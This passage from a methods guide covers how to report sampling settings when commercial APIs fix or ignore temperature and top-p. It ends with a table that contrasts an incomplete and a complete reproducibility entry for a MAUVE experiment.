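Anthropic has made similar changes. Its models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not accept top-k or support setting top-p. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, setting temperature, top-p or top-k can cause an error (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

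| Service and model | Can users set the temperature? | What happens to a custom value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 reasoning models | Usually not; fixed at 1 | Error |
| Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | Can cause an error |
| OpenRouter, Claude 5 Sonnet | No | Ignored |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | No | Cannot be changed |
| DeepSeek | Yes; default 1.0 | Applied |

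An ignored setting is more dangerous than a rejected one because a researcher could report temperature 0.7 for a run that used some other value. A sweep of ignored temperatures would produce a flat line, which could be mistaken for evidence that temperature has no effect. Intermediaries add to the risk. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests with these settings succeed but the settings do nothing. To check, a researcher can send the same prompt many times at the lowest and highest temperatures and compare how varied the answers are.

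Even where users can choose a temperature, the same value may have different effects on different services. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 1.5 for creative writing, but at that temperature top-p 0.9 allowed tens of thousands of tokens per step on many open models.

A hidden sampler may also include steps that users cannot set. Since November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some other Claude models has carried a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that identifies it as AI-generated. Sonnet 4.6 text generated with non-default sampling settings might not carry it. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing which tokens the model picks, so two runs of Sonnet 4.6 at different temperatures may also differ in whether a watermark affected their token choices.

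Researchers who use such a service can still report the exact model name, the date, the company that handled the request, the full prompt, the output limit, the number of requests and any setting that remains. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes the remaining setting on that model, a thinking level that can be low, medium or high. It controls how much the model reasons, not how randomly it picks tokens, so it cannot replace a temperature sweep. The system instruction also matters more, because Google now recommends writing explicit rules there to make output more consistent.

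Researchers who send no sampling settings to a text-generation service should say so, instead of reporting a default that the service does not document. They should also publish the generated texts, so that others can recompute repetition counts, MAUVE and generation perplexity under a separate scoring model without access to the sampler.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* shows how to report sampling settings for a mix of models. It lists temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 42 and a limit of 6,000 tokens for the seven models tested, and separately lists temperature 1 and the token limit for each OpenAI reasoning model that helped with the analysis.

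### A complete entry and an incomplete one

Both entries below are invented. They describe the same experiment, in which an open base model continues news articles.

| Item | Typical incomplete entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B base, 16-bit weights, with the identifier of the downloaded version |
| Prompts | News articles | First 35 tokens of 7,000 news articles, no chat template |
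| Sampler | Top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0.9, then top-p 0.95; no other thresholds or penalties |
| Software and hardware | Not stated | vLLM 0.11.0 with its built-in sampler, on one A100 graphics processor |
| Length and stopping | Not stated | At most 400 new tokens; the model may stop earlier |
| Seeds and samples | Not stated | One text per prompt for each of five seeds |
| Choice of setting | "Best-performing" | Highest MAUVE among 12 settings on 2,000 prompts; 12 settings for the rival system too; all scores published |
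| MAUVE procedure | "Standard" | The other 5,000 prompts; 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts; 500 clusters; scaling constant 5; half a text of smoothing per cluster; ELECTRA embeddings; vectors compressed to 90% of variance |
| Reference corpus | Not stated | The human continuations of the same 5,000 articles, cut to the same maximum length |
| Result | MAUVE 0.95 | MAUVE 0.93, standard deviation 0.006 over five seeds; human text against other human text scores 0.97 |
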